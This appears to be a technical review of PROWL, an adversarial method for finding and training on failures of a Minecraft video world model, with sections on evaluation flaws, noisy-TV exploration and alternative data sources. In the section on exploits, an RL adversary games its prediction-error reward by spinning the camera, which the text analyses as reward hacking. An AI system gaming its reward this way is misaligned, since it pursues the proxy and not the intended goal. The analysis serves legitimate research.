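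Under the pretrained model, the hardest 30 clips had an average latent error 0.337 above the overall mean. If a fifth of the variance between clips comes from luck, running the same model again with fresh noise would lower the average error on these clips by about 0.067 (a fifth of 0.337) and raise it on the easier clips by 0.015. The baseline's error fell by 0.072 on the hard clips and rose by 0.012 on the easier ones. One fifth is a guess, but the match shows that luck of a plausible size could explain nearly all of the baseline's apparent progress in latent error on the hard clips.

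Flow error is different because it fell on the easier clips too. It was 26.8 pixels for the pretrained model, 24.9 for the baseline and 24.1 for PROWL. The comparison between PROWL and the baseline also mostly avoids the problem, since the hard clips weren't chosen using either model's errors. Rerunning the pretrained model on the hard clips with fresh noise would settle the question and take very little compute.

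### Failures that other adversaries found

For the remaining tests in the next table, Güzel and colleagues report the run with the strong anchor. Higher is better for SSIM, and lower is better for the other metrics.

| Test | Measure | Pretrained | Baseline | PROWL, strong anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other adversaries' failures | Latent | 0.8261 | 0.7265 | 0.6846 |
| Other adversaries' failures | LPIPS | 0.5589 | 0.5484 | 0.5344 |
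| New FindCave clips | Latent | 0.5566 | 0.5444 | 0.5255 |
| New FindCave clips | LPIPS | 0.4385 | 0.4298 | 0.4245 |
| Rollout after 10 seconds | LPIPS | 0.7432 | 0.7447 | 0.6947 |
| Rollout after 10 seconds | SSIM | 0.4226 | 0.4491 | 0.4685 |

The first test takes 64 trajectories from each of six buffers. Each model is tested only on buffers it did not train on, so it cannot do well by memorising its own examples. PROWL's latent error was 5.8% below the baseline's, and its flow error was up to 8.9% lower. These are large gains by the standards of the paper, but the protocol is flawed because each model is not tested on its own buffer, so the models' errors are averaged over different trajectories.

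It is also unclear where these buffers came from. Güzel and colleagues mention six PROWL configurations but list only five combinations of anchor weight and flow weight. If the sixth buffer is the baseline's, the baseline is tested on five adversaries' buffers, while each PROWL model is tested on four adversaries' buffers and one of ordinary play. If both models had an error of 0.74 on every adversary's buffer and 0.60 on ordinary play, the baseline would average 0.74 and PROWL 0.712, so PROWL would appear 3.8% better even though the models were equally good. If the sixth buffer came from another adversary, this bias would disappear. PROWL might then even be at a disadvantage, because an adversary with a strong anchor probably finds milder failures than the others, and the model trained against it would not be tested on those. Testing all the models on the same buffers, none of which any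 model had trained on, would avoid the problem.

The trajectories may also be less new than they seem. According to the paper's table of settings, the world seed in every run is 5,000 plus the iteration number. Different adversaries therefore started in the same places, and a model trained on one buffer had already trained on much of the scenery in the others. The baseline presumably followed the same rule, so this overlap would inflate both models' gains over the pretrained model more than PROWL's gain over the baseline.

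### FindCave and the ten-second rollouts

The FindCave test checks whether adversarial training damaged what the model learned in pretraining. There was no sign of damage on 64 new clips, where PROWL's latent error was 5.6% lower than the pretrained model's and 3.5% lower than the baseline's. The human clips mixed into the fine-tuning data probably prevented forgetting in both models.

In the long test, the model predicts 18 chunks in a row, or 10.8 seconds, on 30 clips from BASALT. Güzel and colleagues compare only the 200th frame of each rollout with the true frame. PROWL's LPIPS was 6.7% lower than the baseline's, while the baseline did no better than the pretrained model. They take this as evidence that improvements in short predictions accumulate over a rollout. That is plausible and fits the way errors grow when a model predicts from its own output. The error at each second of the same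 clips would be better evidence than one frame.

This gain is harder to interpret than the one on the short clips. The model's window covers about four seconds, so by the tenth second it contains no true frames. In most clips, the camera will have reached terrain that was not visible at the start, which even an excellent model could not predict. A low LPIPS may therefore partly reflect images with fewer artefacts or less washed-out colours, whether or not they show the right place. The paper reports no flow error for these rollouts, so it is unclear whether the model still followed the player's actions after ten seconds. PROWL's 0.69 is also worse than the 0.63 that the other PROWL run scored on the hardest tenth of the short clips.

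### The 27 new action combinations

The last test is whether the adversary finds behaviour that ordinary data lack. Güzel and colleagues label each 24-frame window by what the player mostly does. The camera part of the label is "rot" if the camera moves by more than 8° on average, "look" if it moves by more than 3°, and empty otherwise. The label also includes a tag for each of seven kinds of button press if that kind is active in more than 30% of the window, or 20% for jumping. For example, a window in which the player turns fast while sprinting forward and sidestepping is labelled "rot+fwd+sprint+strafe".

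This scheme allows $3 \times 2^7 = 384$ labels. The adversaries produced 27 that occurred neither in the human recordings nor in the baseline's buffer, all of them new combinations of familiar buttons. If the camera average is per frame, "rot" means the camera turns more than 190° in 1.2 seconds, and human players rarely turn that fast while pressing several other keys.

A label can also be new for trivial reasons. Holding the attack button for 29% of a window gives a different label from holding it for 31%. The baseline's buffer holds only 256 trajectories, so a combination that the reference policy produces once in 200 windows would be missing from a random sample of that size 28% of the time. The human recordings are a far larger sample, so a combination's absence from them is stronger evidence that it is new.

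Averaged over the 27 combinations, PROWL with the moderate anchor had a flow error 11.5% below the pretrained model's and 9.1% below the baseline's. Its latent error was 4.5% lower than the baseline's, and its LPIPS was 3.5% lower. Here extra fine-tuning on ordinary play explains only about a quarter of the improvement in flow error, compared with 72% on the held-out tasks. This is consistent with the adversary teaching the model something the baseline had no chance to learn.

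But the test trajectories come from all the PROWL buffers together, and the moderate-anchor run, whose model is being tested, contributed the most. Güzel and colleagues describe leaving out a model's own buffer when testing it on other adversaries' failures, but they don't mention doing so here. If they left nothing out, PROWL's model was tested partly on trajectories it had trained on, perhaps dozens of times each. The result would then show that the model can learn these combinations from examples, but not whether it can handle them in new places. Repeating the test in new worlds, with a script playing each combination, would answer this.

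Hawke describes a case of the same kind in Odyssey's announcement. The adversary learned to turn 180° and dash, a manoeuvre absent from the human demonstrations. The baseline's picture collapsed halfway through the turn, while PROWL's model rendered the turn faithfully. Other examples show blocks that stay where the player put them and waterfalls that keep flowing. A single misplaced block barely changes an average over the whole image, so these examples cover abilities that the paper's numbers do not. But Odyssey selected these examples to present its method.

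### One run per setting

Güzel and colleagues trained each configuration once so that they could use their compute to try more configurations, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. Training the same network with a different random seed gives a somewhat different model, so it is unclear how much of a 4% margin is noise.

The choice of settings may also inflate PROWL's margin. The tests on new tasks and new combinations use the moderate anchor, and the other three use the strong anchor. Güzel and colleagues say that they tested each setting where its design predicted gains. That is fair if they made those predictions before seeing the results, but if they matched settings to tests afterwards, some of the margin may come from choosing the best result for each test. The best of five equally good settings would be expected to beat their average by about 1.16 standard deviations of the run-to-run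 noise, so a standard deviation of 0.87 pixels would be enough to produce PROWL's whole 1.01-pixel advantage in flow error on the new tasks.

PROWL beat the baseline on every measure in every test, with two different settings. If the differences were only noise, the baseline would probably have done better in at least one comparison. However, results from the same run are not independent, which weakens this evidence. The adversary most likely helps a little, and more on fast or unusual movement than elsewhere.

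The world model in these experiments was first trained on the FindCave demonstrations, which last 91 hours and are narrower than the 2,541 hours of contractor play used to train Dreamer 4. No experiment compares PROWL with a model pretrained on broader recordings like these, or starts PROWL from one. Adversarial training may therefore have corrected errors that more varied demonstrations would have prevented. Güzel and colleagues also did not use any of their models for planning or to train a policy, so their results concern only prediction.

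### What other Minecraft evaluations measure

A world model that ignores actions can still predict recorded play well. Nam and colleagues point out that such a model must fail when a test applies other familiar actions in the same state, because it predicts the same outcome for all of them. Most Minecraft evaluations use ordinary play, so they can miss this failure completely.

Guo and colleagues cut VPT recordings into 16-frame clips and randomly assigned 10 million to training and 1,000 to testing. Each clip lasts 0.8 seconds, so most test clips probably have their immediate neighbours in the training set. To score action-following, they used VPT's inverse dynamics model to infer actions from the generated video, and compared these with the actions given to the world model. Their largest model had an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect, and the open version of Oasis had 0.41. The score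 correlated moderately with experienced players' ratings (0.56 on 20 clips).

In their breakdown by action, a 700-million-parameter version of the model scored 0.499 on dropping an item, which players seldom do, against 0.68 to 0.80 on the other actions. The F1 score appears to be an average over two classes, "drop" and "no drop". If so, 0.499 is about what a model would score if its video never showed a recognisable drop, since it would get almost 1 for "no drop" and 0 for "drop". The fault could also lie with the inverse dynamics model, which was trained on contractors' play and may be poor at recognising anything that contractors seldom did. That would make its results on the adversary's 27 combinations doubtful.

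*Matrix-Game* (2025) introduces a 17-billion-parameter world model and a benchmark, GameWorld Score. The benchmark tests movement keys, jumping, attacking and eight directions of camera movement, along with image quality and physical consistency. The training data balance 14 Minecraft settings and the basic actions, which should help with rare ones. But the developers stopped recording when the agent was close to death, stuck or in a menu, and they left out sequences with abrupt camera turns, arguing that these make smooth video harder to learn. A model can therefore score well on standard commands without any practice at fast turns, where PROWL's pretrained model made some of its largest errors.

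*OnlyAct* (2026) tests more directly whether a model uses its actions. It fine-tunes pretrained world models on a small set of labelled clips, then generates video under the correct action and under others. If the correct action gives no better match to the true video than the wrong ones, the model is not using the action. A classifier recognised the commanded action in 82.1% of the generated Minecraft frames, compared with 33.3% by chance. However, the classifier had few actions to choose from, so the test covers only simple commands.

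In the most informative experiment on unfamiliar pairs of scenery and action, Hafner and colleagues showed Dreamer 4 the Nether only in videos without actions. They also varied how much of the ordinary training video came with actions. With actions for 10 of the 2,541 hours, the model achieved 53% of the PSNR gain it would get from having all of them, and with 100 hours it achieved 85%. A model can evidently learn what the controls do from few examples and apply them to many scenes. The actions in both experiments came from people playing normally, so neither experiment tests button combinations that nobody pressed.

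*H3-World* (2026) tests such combinations more cleanly, using a video world model outside Minecraft. The training data contain 83 of the 135 valid pairs of a character command and a camera command. The model was tested on a missing pair whose two commands each occurred in other pairs, and it followed both. Memorisation cannot explain this result, but the evidence consists of example videos for a single pair.

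Wang and colleagues, in their survey of world models for embodied intelligence, recommend starting several times from the same state and changing only the action, its timing or the route. Guo and colleagues show videos of several actions from one starting image, but without the true outcomes for comparison. According to *WorldRoamBench* (2026), existing physics benchmarks rarely evaluate whether a user's action should cause a specific physical effect, such as a collision. In Minecraft, the game itself could supply the true outcome of every action from every starting state, including whether a block broke.

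## When is high prediction error a bad training target?

PROWL rewards its agent for raising the world model's prediction error, on the assumption that the model has most to learn where its error is high. This assumption fails if the outcome is random, if the agent causes errors by acting in ways no user would, or if the error mostly reflects colour or movement. Even when the errors are worth correcting, training on them can make the model worse elsewhere.

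### Noise that no model can learn

Imagine a television with 200 pixels, each of which turns black (0) or white (1) on a coin flip at every frame. The best single prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the distance between the predicted and true screens is

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.5^2} \approx 7.07$$

Suppose one television shows random pixels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and another always shows the same pattern of 0s and 1s. The best prediction for each random pixel is 0.5, so the model's error on the noise stays the same however long it trains. Before the model has learned the fixed pattern, 0.5 is its best prediction there too, so both televisions start with the same error. As the model learns, its error on the pattern falls to zero, and an agent rewarded for prediction error has more and more reason to watch the noise.

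Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes two forms of it, one where the noise is already present somewhere in the environment and one where the agent can produce it at will. The paper separates two kinds of uncertainty that prediction error mixes together: epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce.

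A diffusion model that had learned the coin flips perfectly would have a higher error than a model that outputs plain grey. It would generate a random black-and-white pattern with about half of its pixels wrong, so its distance from the true screen would be about $\sqrt{100} = 10$, compared with 7.07 for plain grey. PROWL compares a generated video with the recording in much the same way, so random outcomes probably raise its latent prediction error even where the model is as good as it can be.

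### Rewarding progress instead of error

The usual remedy is to reward learning progress, the fall in error, instead of the error itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both rewards in 1991. The simplest progress reward is the model's error on a transition before one training step on it, minus its error after.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several rewards in a grid of 900 cells, each with a 200-pixel television. The televisions in the left half always show the same pattern, while coin flips set the pixels in the right half. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured the model's average error on the left half, which is learnable, over five runs.

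| Agent's reward | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 |
| Error minus a learned noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 |

The agent that sought out high error soon stopped visiting the learnable half, and its model ended up no better there than one that predicts 0.5 for every pixel. The agent rewarded for one-step progress did much better, but still worse than a random walk. Bhaskara and Wang blame the noise in an estimate based on a single observation, and the fact that the error after one step is a poor guide to the final error while the model is still learning. Another reason is probably that a training step on one coin-flip pattern moves the prediction slightly towards that pattern. If each pixel's error falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the distance falls from 7.07 to 6.93, and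 the agent gets a reward of 0.14 for progress that disappears at the next flip.

Bhaskara and Wang base their reward on the fall in error across every transition visited so far. When this is summed over training, the intermediate errors cancel, leaving each transition's error when the agent visited it minus its error at the end of training. Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors that remain after each training step. For a coin-flip cell, the estimate approaches 7.07 and the reward goes to zero. The critic came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps, because it is easier to learn how hard a television is to predict than to learn what it shows. However, the experiment uses a small grid world, and Bhaskara and Wang have not tested the method on images of the size that video models handle.

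Hou and colleagues get around the one-step problem by measuring progress on observations that the model has not trained on. Their method updates the model in rounds. A second network $g$ learns to predict the error that the previous round's model would make, and the reward is

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error on the observation that has just arrived. If the error in a corridor has halved since the last round, the reward there is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. In front of a noisy television, it averages zero.

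They tested this in MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, and counted how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each agent reached. In the noisy version, an extra control freezes the car and, like the remote control, returns random numbers.

| Agent's reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
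| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Agents trained on prediction error explored far less once noise was available. Learning progress did best with noise, though its lead over disagreement is smaller than the variation between its five runs. Without noise, it explored less than either alternative, so switching to learning progress can reduce exploration in environments that don't need protection from noise.

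An agent may also have to pass through noise to reach something it can learn. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) handles this with a reward of the form

$$r = V_{\text{epi}} - \lambda \log\!\left(1 + \frac{[V_{\text{ale}} - \alpha \tilde V_{\text{epi}}]_+}{\sigma_0^2}\right)$$

$V_{\text{epi}}$ estimates the reducible uncertainty at the current state, and $V_{\text{ale}}$ estimates the noise. $\tilde V_{\text{epi}}$ is the reducible uncertainty a few steps ahead, and the bracketed term is set to zero when it is negative. The agent is therefore not penalized for noise that leads to informative states.

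Minecraft also has unpredictable outcomes. When the player turns around, land that was never on screen comes into view. Training can teach the model how fast the view should move, but not which hill will appear. PROWL's progress term doesn't steer training away from these states, because it lowers priority only where the error is falling.

### Exploits: the spinning camera

In PROWL's run with the weakest anchor (a KL weight of 0.5), the agent learned to spin the camera, which quickly brings unseen land into view. Late in training, it moved the camera about twice as fast as the agents in the other runs. In the successful runs, the average latent error in the buffer rose as the agent found hard cases and then fell as the model learned them, but in the weakly anchored run it stayed high. That run also contributed none of the 27 new combinations of actions.

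The zero in this last result shows that the agent did not combine its spinning with new sets of keys. Its extra speed could not have counted as new, because the labels that define a combination put every average camera movement above 8° in one class. A turn of 10° and one of 20° therefore count as the same behaviour.

Güzel and colleagues call the spinning reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*) define a proxy reward as unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward. They prove that if the agent may choose any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only when either it or the true reward is constant. Prediction error is a proxy for how much the model will improve on cases that matter, so some policy can always exploit it. Limiting the choice of policies can help, since non-trivial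 unhackable pairs of rewards exist for finite sets of policies. The KL anchor also limits the choice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for that kind of limit.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that is easier to check, in which a policy is hacking its reward if it earns less true reward than some base policy. For PROWL, the base policy would be the reference policy, and the spinning agent would be hacking its reward if its data improved the world model less than the reference policy's ordinary play did. Güzel and colleagues say that the weakly anchored run transferred poorly, but their tables of test results cover only runs with stronger anchors.

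### Novel and learnable

Güzel and colleagues want the agent to find failures that are both novel and learnable. The criterion comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the loss of a model that has seen the first $t$ items in a sequence and has to predict item $T$. The sequence is novel if, for any $t$ and any later $T$, some item $T'$ further on is harder still:

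$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always helps, so that for $t < t' < T$

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

Plain television static isn't novel, because once the model knows the probabilities, no frame is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, what it shows isn't learnable, because the old channels contain no information about the next one.

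According to Güzel and colleagues, all the agents delivered novelty, but only the well-anchored ones also delivered learnability. Yet they describe the weakly anchored agent's spinning as "technically learnable", and object that it takes up the model's capacity and produces visual artefacts. If the spins are learnable, the formal criterion does not exclude them. The buffer's high error doesn't settle whether they are learnable, since the agent may have supplied new spins as fast as the model learned the old ones. The underlying objection seems to be that predicting spins well isn't useful. Hughes and colleagues leave judgements of usefulness to whoever chooses the loss function. In PROWL, the anchor determines which behaviour counts as relevant, by including whatever the reference policy might do.

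A tight anchor has the opposite problem. The run with a KL weight of 1.5 found fewer new combinations than the runs at 1.0. The useful range in these experiments is therefore narrow, and its limits are uncertain because there was only one run per setting. A different game or reference policy would need its own search. The agent's KL divergence from the reference policy and its average camera speed help with that search, because both separated the bad run from the others during training.

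### Error that reflects appearance

Latent prediction error also responds to changes unrelated to dynamics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested three world models on 256 episodes of the block-pushing task Push-T. To measure the effect of a wrong action, they kept the true outcome fixed and compared the model's error when given the correct action with its error when given the reversed one. To measure the effect of colour, they rotated the hue of a scene in which nothing moved. They matched the sizes of the two changes in raw pixels, which paired a hue rotation of 60° with actions at 0.75 of full strength.

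The table gives the average latent errors for DINO-WM, the model that predicts image features.

| Scene | Unchanged | After the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, then recoloured | 0.06199 | 0.11175 | 0.04977 |
| Moving, then with reversed action | 0.21855 | 0.22163 | 0.00307 |

Changing the hue raised the error 16 times as much as reversing the action. For JEPA-WM, which uses the same image encoder, changing the hue raised the error by 0.01738 and reversing the action raised it by 0.00284, a ratio of about six.

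The recoloured still scene has the larger increase in error, but the moving scene with the wrong action has twice the total error, because it was already hard to predict with the correct action. Hansen and Wang normalise their signals by scene motion for the same reason. For a third model, LeWorldModel, the recoloured scene has both the larger increase and the higher total error.

Under either reading, total latent error is a poor basis for a curriculum. An agent rewarded for it in DINO-WM would get the largest reward from movement, a sizeable reward from odd colours, and almost none when the model gets the action backwards. This supports PROWL's separate flow term, although PROWL's latent codes come from a video compressor and may respond differently.

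A block that suddenly changes colour is arguably surprising, so a good model should have a high error on it. Hristov and colleagues therefore also recoloured entire clips, so that no colour changed partway through. In LeWorldModel, painting the block the same blue as the agent gave a higher error than an equally large change to orange. The gap was 0.493 when only the final frame was recoloured and 0.111 when the whole clip was, so colour still affected the error without a sudden change. For V-JEPA2-L, a video model without action inputs, shifting the hue of whole clips of colliding objects lowered the error slightly.

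A fixed cutoff for what counts as a failure is risky for similar reasons. In another of their tests, a ball fell towards a solid platform or a hole, and either stopped at that height or kept falling. The larger model, V-JEPA2-G, had a higher average error when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, even with the platform, where stopping is correct. A cutoff fitted on separate scenes flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips as impossible.

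### Forgetting ordinary cases

Training on failures can also make a model worse at what it had already learned. In *Frozen in Time*, Mian, Cranmer and colleagues (2026) measured this in Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter simulator trained on many kinds of physical simulation. They fine-tuned it on simulated flow around a cylinder, then tested it on ten of its original datasets. After 20 epochs, the one-step error had risen on all ten, by 7% on the least affected and 35-fold on the worst. The largest ratios are a little misleading because they can come from very small starting errors. The 35-fold rise was from 0.001 to 0.037, while the error on sound waves in a maze rose tenfold to about 0.40.

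Mian and colleagues explained 82% of the variation in these losses with two measurements taken before fine-tuning: how much a dataset's frames change from one to the next, and how similar the network's internal features for that dataset are to those for the new task. Losses were larger on datasets more similar to the new task. The analysis covered only ten datasets, but it suggests that a model trained on an adversary's frantic turns may lose accuracy on ordinary turns before it loses any on crafting menus.

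Mixing in even a little old data prevents most of this forgetting. When Mian and colleagues fine-tuned the model again, on laboratory recordings of the same flow, its rollout error on the simulated flow rose from 0.045 to 0.377. With 1% simulated data in the training mix, the error stayed below 0.13. With over 60%, the model did better on the simulations than it had before this fine-tuning.

Robot policies show the same effect. *RECALL* (2026) fine-tuned a policy on recordings of recoveries from its own failures, which is close to what an adversarial curriculum does. When fine-tuned on only the new recordings, the policy succeeded in 28.4% of trials overall and 0.4% of trials on the tasks the recordings came from. With old data mixed in, it succeeded in 72.4% and 49.2%, respectively.

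PROWL showed no such forgetting on ordinary cave-finding clips. Güzel and colleagues credit the human play in its training mixture, but they didn't train a version without human play, and the frozen layers and low learning rate may also have helped.

Keeping old data may prevent forgetting in the world model but not in the agent. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained an agent on four small grid-world tasks in a row and kept all its past data. By the end, the world model predicted the rewards of the task the agent forgot most as well as it ever had, but the agent's score on that task had fallen from at least 0.6 to between 0.25 and 0.51. PROWL's adversary is also a policy that learns from a shifting reward, so it may lose the ability to produce failures it found earlier, and the buffer keeps recordings of only some of those failures.

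### Collapse onto one kind of failure

An agent rewarded for prediction error has no incentive to look for a second failure while the first still earns reward. PROWL's buffer can strengthen this tendency because it scores each trajectory relative to the others it holds. Suppose the buffer is full of spinning trajectories, with an average latent error of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A new trajectory in which the model misplaces a block has an error of 0.75, which is three standard deviations below the mean, so the buffer will probably drop it immediately. PROWL has an entropy bonus that favours varied actions, and it gives some priority to trajectories it has not replayed lately, but it never checks whether two trajectories show the same mistake.

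Li and Leonetti's grid-world editor performed much worse without its reward for diversity. Other curricula also limit how much training concentrates on a few environments. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) rescales each environment's error estimate to a value $\tilde\Delta$ between 0 and 1, then chooses environments with probability proportional to $\exp(\tilde\Delta/\eta)$. The environment with the highest estimated error is then at most $e^{1/\eta}$ times as likely to be chosen as the one with the lowest, which is 2.7 times at $\eta = 1$ and 148 times at $\eta = 0.2$. It also draws some environments at random. *cMALC-D* (2025), a curriculum for traffic-light control, blends different traffic conditions to keep its training scenarios from becoming alike.

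### Tests for a training target

These tests check whether a score is worth training on. They need a simulator, a spare copy of the model and a few hundred saved trajectories.

1. Fine-tune the copy on half of the highest-scoring trajectories and measure its error on the other half, which should come from different worlds. If the error on the second half does not fall, the score is mostly finding noise.
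2. Add noise on purpose, such as a wall of random pixels, and see whether the agent leaves it alone. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) does something similar for its own measure of learning progress, using groups of tasks whose labels contain 0%, 50%, 67% or 75% irreducible noise.
3. Keep the true outcome fixed and reverse the actions, then recolour whole clips without changing the actions. Measure each increase from its own unchanged baseline. The reversed actions should raise the score more.
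4. Fine-tune one copy on the adversary's data and another on the same amount of the reference policy's play, and test both on clips that neither policy produced. If the adversary's copy does worse, the agent is exploiting the score.
5. Set aside ordinary clips of several kinds before training starts and measure the error on each kind after every update. Track absolute errors as well as ratios, because a ratio can look alarming when the starting error was close to zero.
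6. Sort the buffer by the type of mistake, not only by the keys pressed, and follow the share of the largest group. If one type keeps growing while the error on it stays the same, tighten the anchor or add a reward for diversity.

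## Is adversarial search better than simpler ways of getting data?

PROWL needs an anchor, a replay buffer and some human play to stop its adversary from seeking out errors the model learns little from. Simpler methods reweight the existing recordings, record more episodes, add failed attempts, or collect data using a reward based on something other than error. Güzel and colleagues compared their adversary only with extra fine-tuning on ordinary play, so we don't know whether it beats these other methods. Studies of those methods found that simple changes produced large gains. In one study, training on episodes from an agent that sought out prediction error made the world model worse at following actions.

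### Rebalancing the recordings

The method that takes the least work is to rebalance the data already collected. Hansen and Wang did this by task, so that each of their 200 tasks supplied 0.5% of the training examples. The share from the 20 tasks with the least data rose from 0.7% to 10%, and the share from the 20 with the most fell from 26% to 10%.

They tried this on the tokenizer alone, the dynamics model alone, and both together. Every run trained both parts for another 30,000 steps, and only the sampling differed. The table shows the change from the original model on held-out recordings of the 200 tasks.

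| Measure | Tokenizer rebalanced | Dynamics rebalanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (dB) | +0.46 | −0.01 | +0.44 |
| Rollout quality (dB) | +0.42 | +0.68 | +0.88 |
| Error ratio with shuffled actions | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.29 |

Rebalancing both parts gave the best rollouts, but no run kept the old sampling for both, so some of the 0.88 dB gain may come from the extra training. If the effects add up, extra training accounts for $0.42 + 0.68 - 0.88 = 0.22$ dB and rebalancing for the remaining 0.66 dB.

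The extra steps take about 5.4 days on a single Nvidia H100 GPU at the speed of the original training. Hansen and Wang also tried weighting the loss instead of changing the sampling, but weighting worked less well.

Rebalancing requires data that is sorted into groups. MMBench2 is already divided into tasks, but Minecraft recordings have no labels for events such as falling sand. They could be grouped by action instead. The scheme that Güzel and colleagues use to label combinations of keys and camera movement would work on human play, and sampling its labels evenly would give rare combinations more weight. Güzel and colleagues did not try this. It could not have supplied the 27 combinations that human players never produced, but it might have achieved part of PROWL's gain on the held-out tasks with almost no extra work.

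### Fifty new episodes per task

Only new recordings can cover situations that are completely missing from the data. Hansen and Wang collected 50 episodes for each of ten unseen and ten familiar tasks, using five methods. The agent did nothing, acted at random, followed an expert policy, was controlled by a person at a keyboard, or sought out likely hallucinations. In the last method, which they call curiosity, the agent uses the world model to simulate many 32-step action sequences, scores each by the tokenizer's round-trip residual, and carries out the first 16 steps of the highest-scoring one before planning again.

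They then fine-tuned the rebalanced model on each dataset. The table shows the results on the ten unseen tasks. Rollout quality is the gain over repeating the last frame. The planning score, from 0 to 1, is the normalised reward of a planner that uses the model, averaged over three episodes per task. Random actions score 0.118.

| New data | Rollout quality (dB) | Rise in error with shuffled actions | Planning score |
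|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 29% | 0.276 |
| No action | +0.66 | 55% | 0.163 |
| Random play | +2.66 | 100% | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.00 | 100% | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 104% | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 142% | 0.362 |
| All sources | +4.02 | 134% | 0.390 |

Adding any new data greatly improved the rollouts because the tokenizer could then represent the scenes. Searching for likely errors improved them by only 0.34 dB more than random play did, and it made the model no more sensitive to its actions. Data from a person pressing keys without a particular goal produced the best rollouts of any single source.

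Half the test clips came from the expert and half from human play, which favours data from those two sources. On expert clips alone, expert data gave 2.64 dB, human play 2.20 dB and random play 1.74 dB. Hansen and Wang conclude that the data source most similar to the test data does best.

Curiosity did better in planning, where it scored 0.097 higher than random play. Its score was about 90% of the score with expert or human data, as Hansen and Wang point out, but the model already scored 0.276 before any new data. Curiosity raised that score by 0.049, which is 57% of the 0.086 gain from expert data. The model trained on all sources scored 0.390, but it had several times as many episodes as the others, so this result does not show that a mixture is better than the same amount of data from one source.

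### Why did random play lower the planning score?

Fine-tuning on random play improved rollout quality by 15 dB, but the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. One likely reason is that the planner looks for actions with a high predicted reward. Random play seldom earns any reward, so fine-tuning on it may teach the model to predict low reward almost everywhere. Episodes in which the agent does nothing should have the same effect more strongly, and they gave the lowest planning score of all.

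Hansen and Wang suggest a second reason, which is that a planner pursuing a goal visits only a narrow part of the possible states, and random play may seldom reach it. In a ball-and-cup task, for example, success depends on what happens near the cup, and an agent that moves at random rarely gets the ball there. The extra accuracy is then mostly in states that the planner never uses.

A third possibility is that the drop is due to chance. Each score is an average over 30 episodes. If episodes of the same task typically differ by about 0.2, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.05, which is as large as the drop. Each dataset also had only one fine-tuning run. The experiment therefore supports the claim that random play did not help planning, but is only weak evidence that it did harm. The gap of 0.134 between random play and expert data is harder to attribute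 to chance.

### Failed attempts as training data

Robot recordings mostly show successes, because people discard failed demonstrations. A world model trained on these recordings can predict a successful lift after a missed grasp. Two recent projects deliberately add failures to the training data.

In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a video world model for testing robot policies, where this mistake makes weak policies look good. To make failures, they restore the starting scene of a successful simulator episode and replay the arm's movements with a small offset that begins before the gripper closes. The simulator's physics then determines what happens. The replay counts as a missed grasp if the object rises by less than a threshold of at most 5 cm. These failures make up 10% of the final fine-tuning data, and the rest comes from the real robot that the model will imitate.

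Wang and colleagues compared success rates in the generated world with those of real robots, for three policies on four tasks. The correlation rose from 0.93 without the failure data to 0.95 with it. With only 12 points, that difference could easily be chance. The fitted lines are more informative. With success rates in per cent, $x$ for the real robot and $y$ for the generated world, they are

$$y = 0.76x + 18.41 \quad \text{(without failures)}, \qquad y = 0.82x + 10.53 \quad \text{(with failures)}$$

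A policy that actually succeeds 20% of the time would score about 34% without the failure data and 27% with them, so the failure data halve the overestimate. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time would score 79% without them and 76% with them. The correlation barely reflects the smaller overestimate, because it is unaffected by any error that raises all the scores by the same amount.

*WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses failures to train a model that predicts compact latent states, which then helps to train a robot policy. Some of the failures come from simulators with noisy controls, shifted objects and scripted mistakes, and others come from half-trained versions of the policy. A half-trained policy tends to fail subtly at decisive moments, such as by letting go slightly too early. These failures probably resemble those of the policy in use, so they provide some of the relevance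 that PROWL gets from its anchor.

Their tests isolate the effect of the failure data. The table gives the policy's success rate (%) on three simulated benchmarks.

| Training | RoboTwin, standard | RoboTwin, randomised | LIBERO | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without a world model | 80.1 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 68.8 | 60.2 |
| World model, successes only | 82.4 | 81.9 | 97.5 | 69.6 | 63.0 |
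| World model, successes and failures | 83.0 | 83.5 | 97.8 | 70.7 | 63.4 |
| The same, plus matched pairs | 85.7 | 86.1 | 98.4 | 72.0 | 64.8 |

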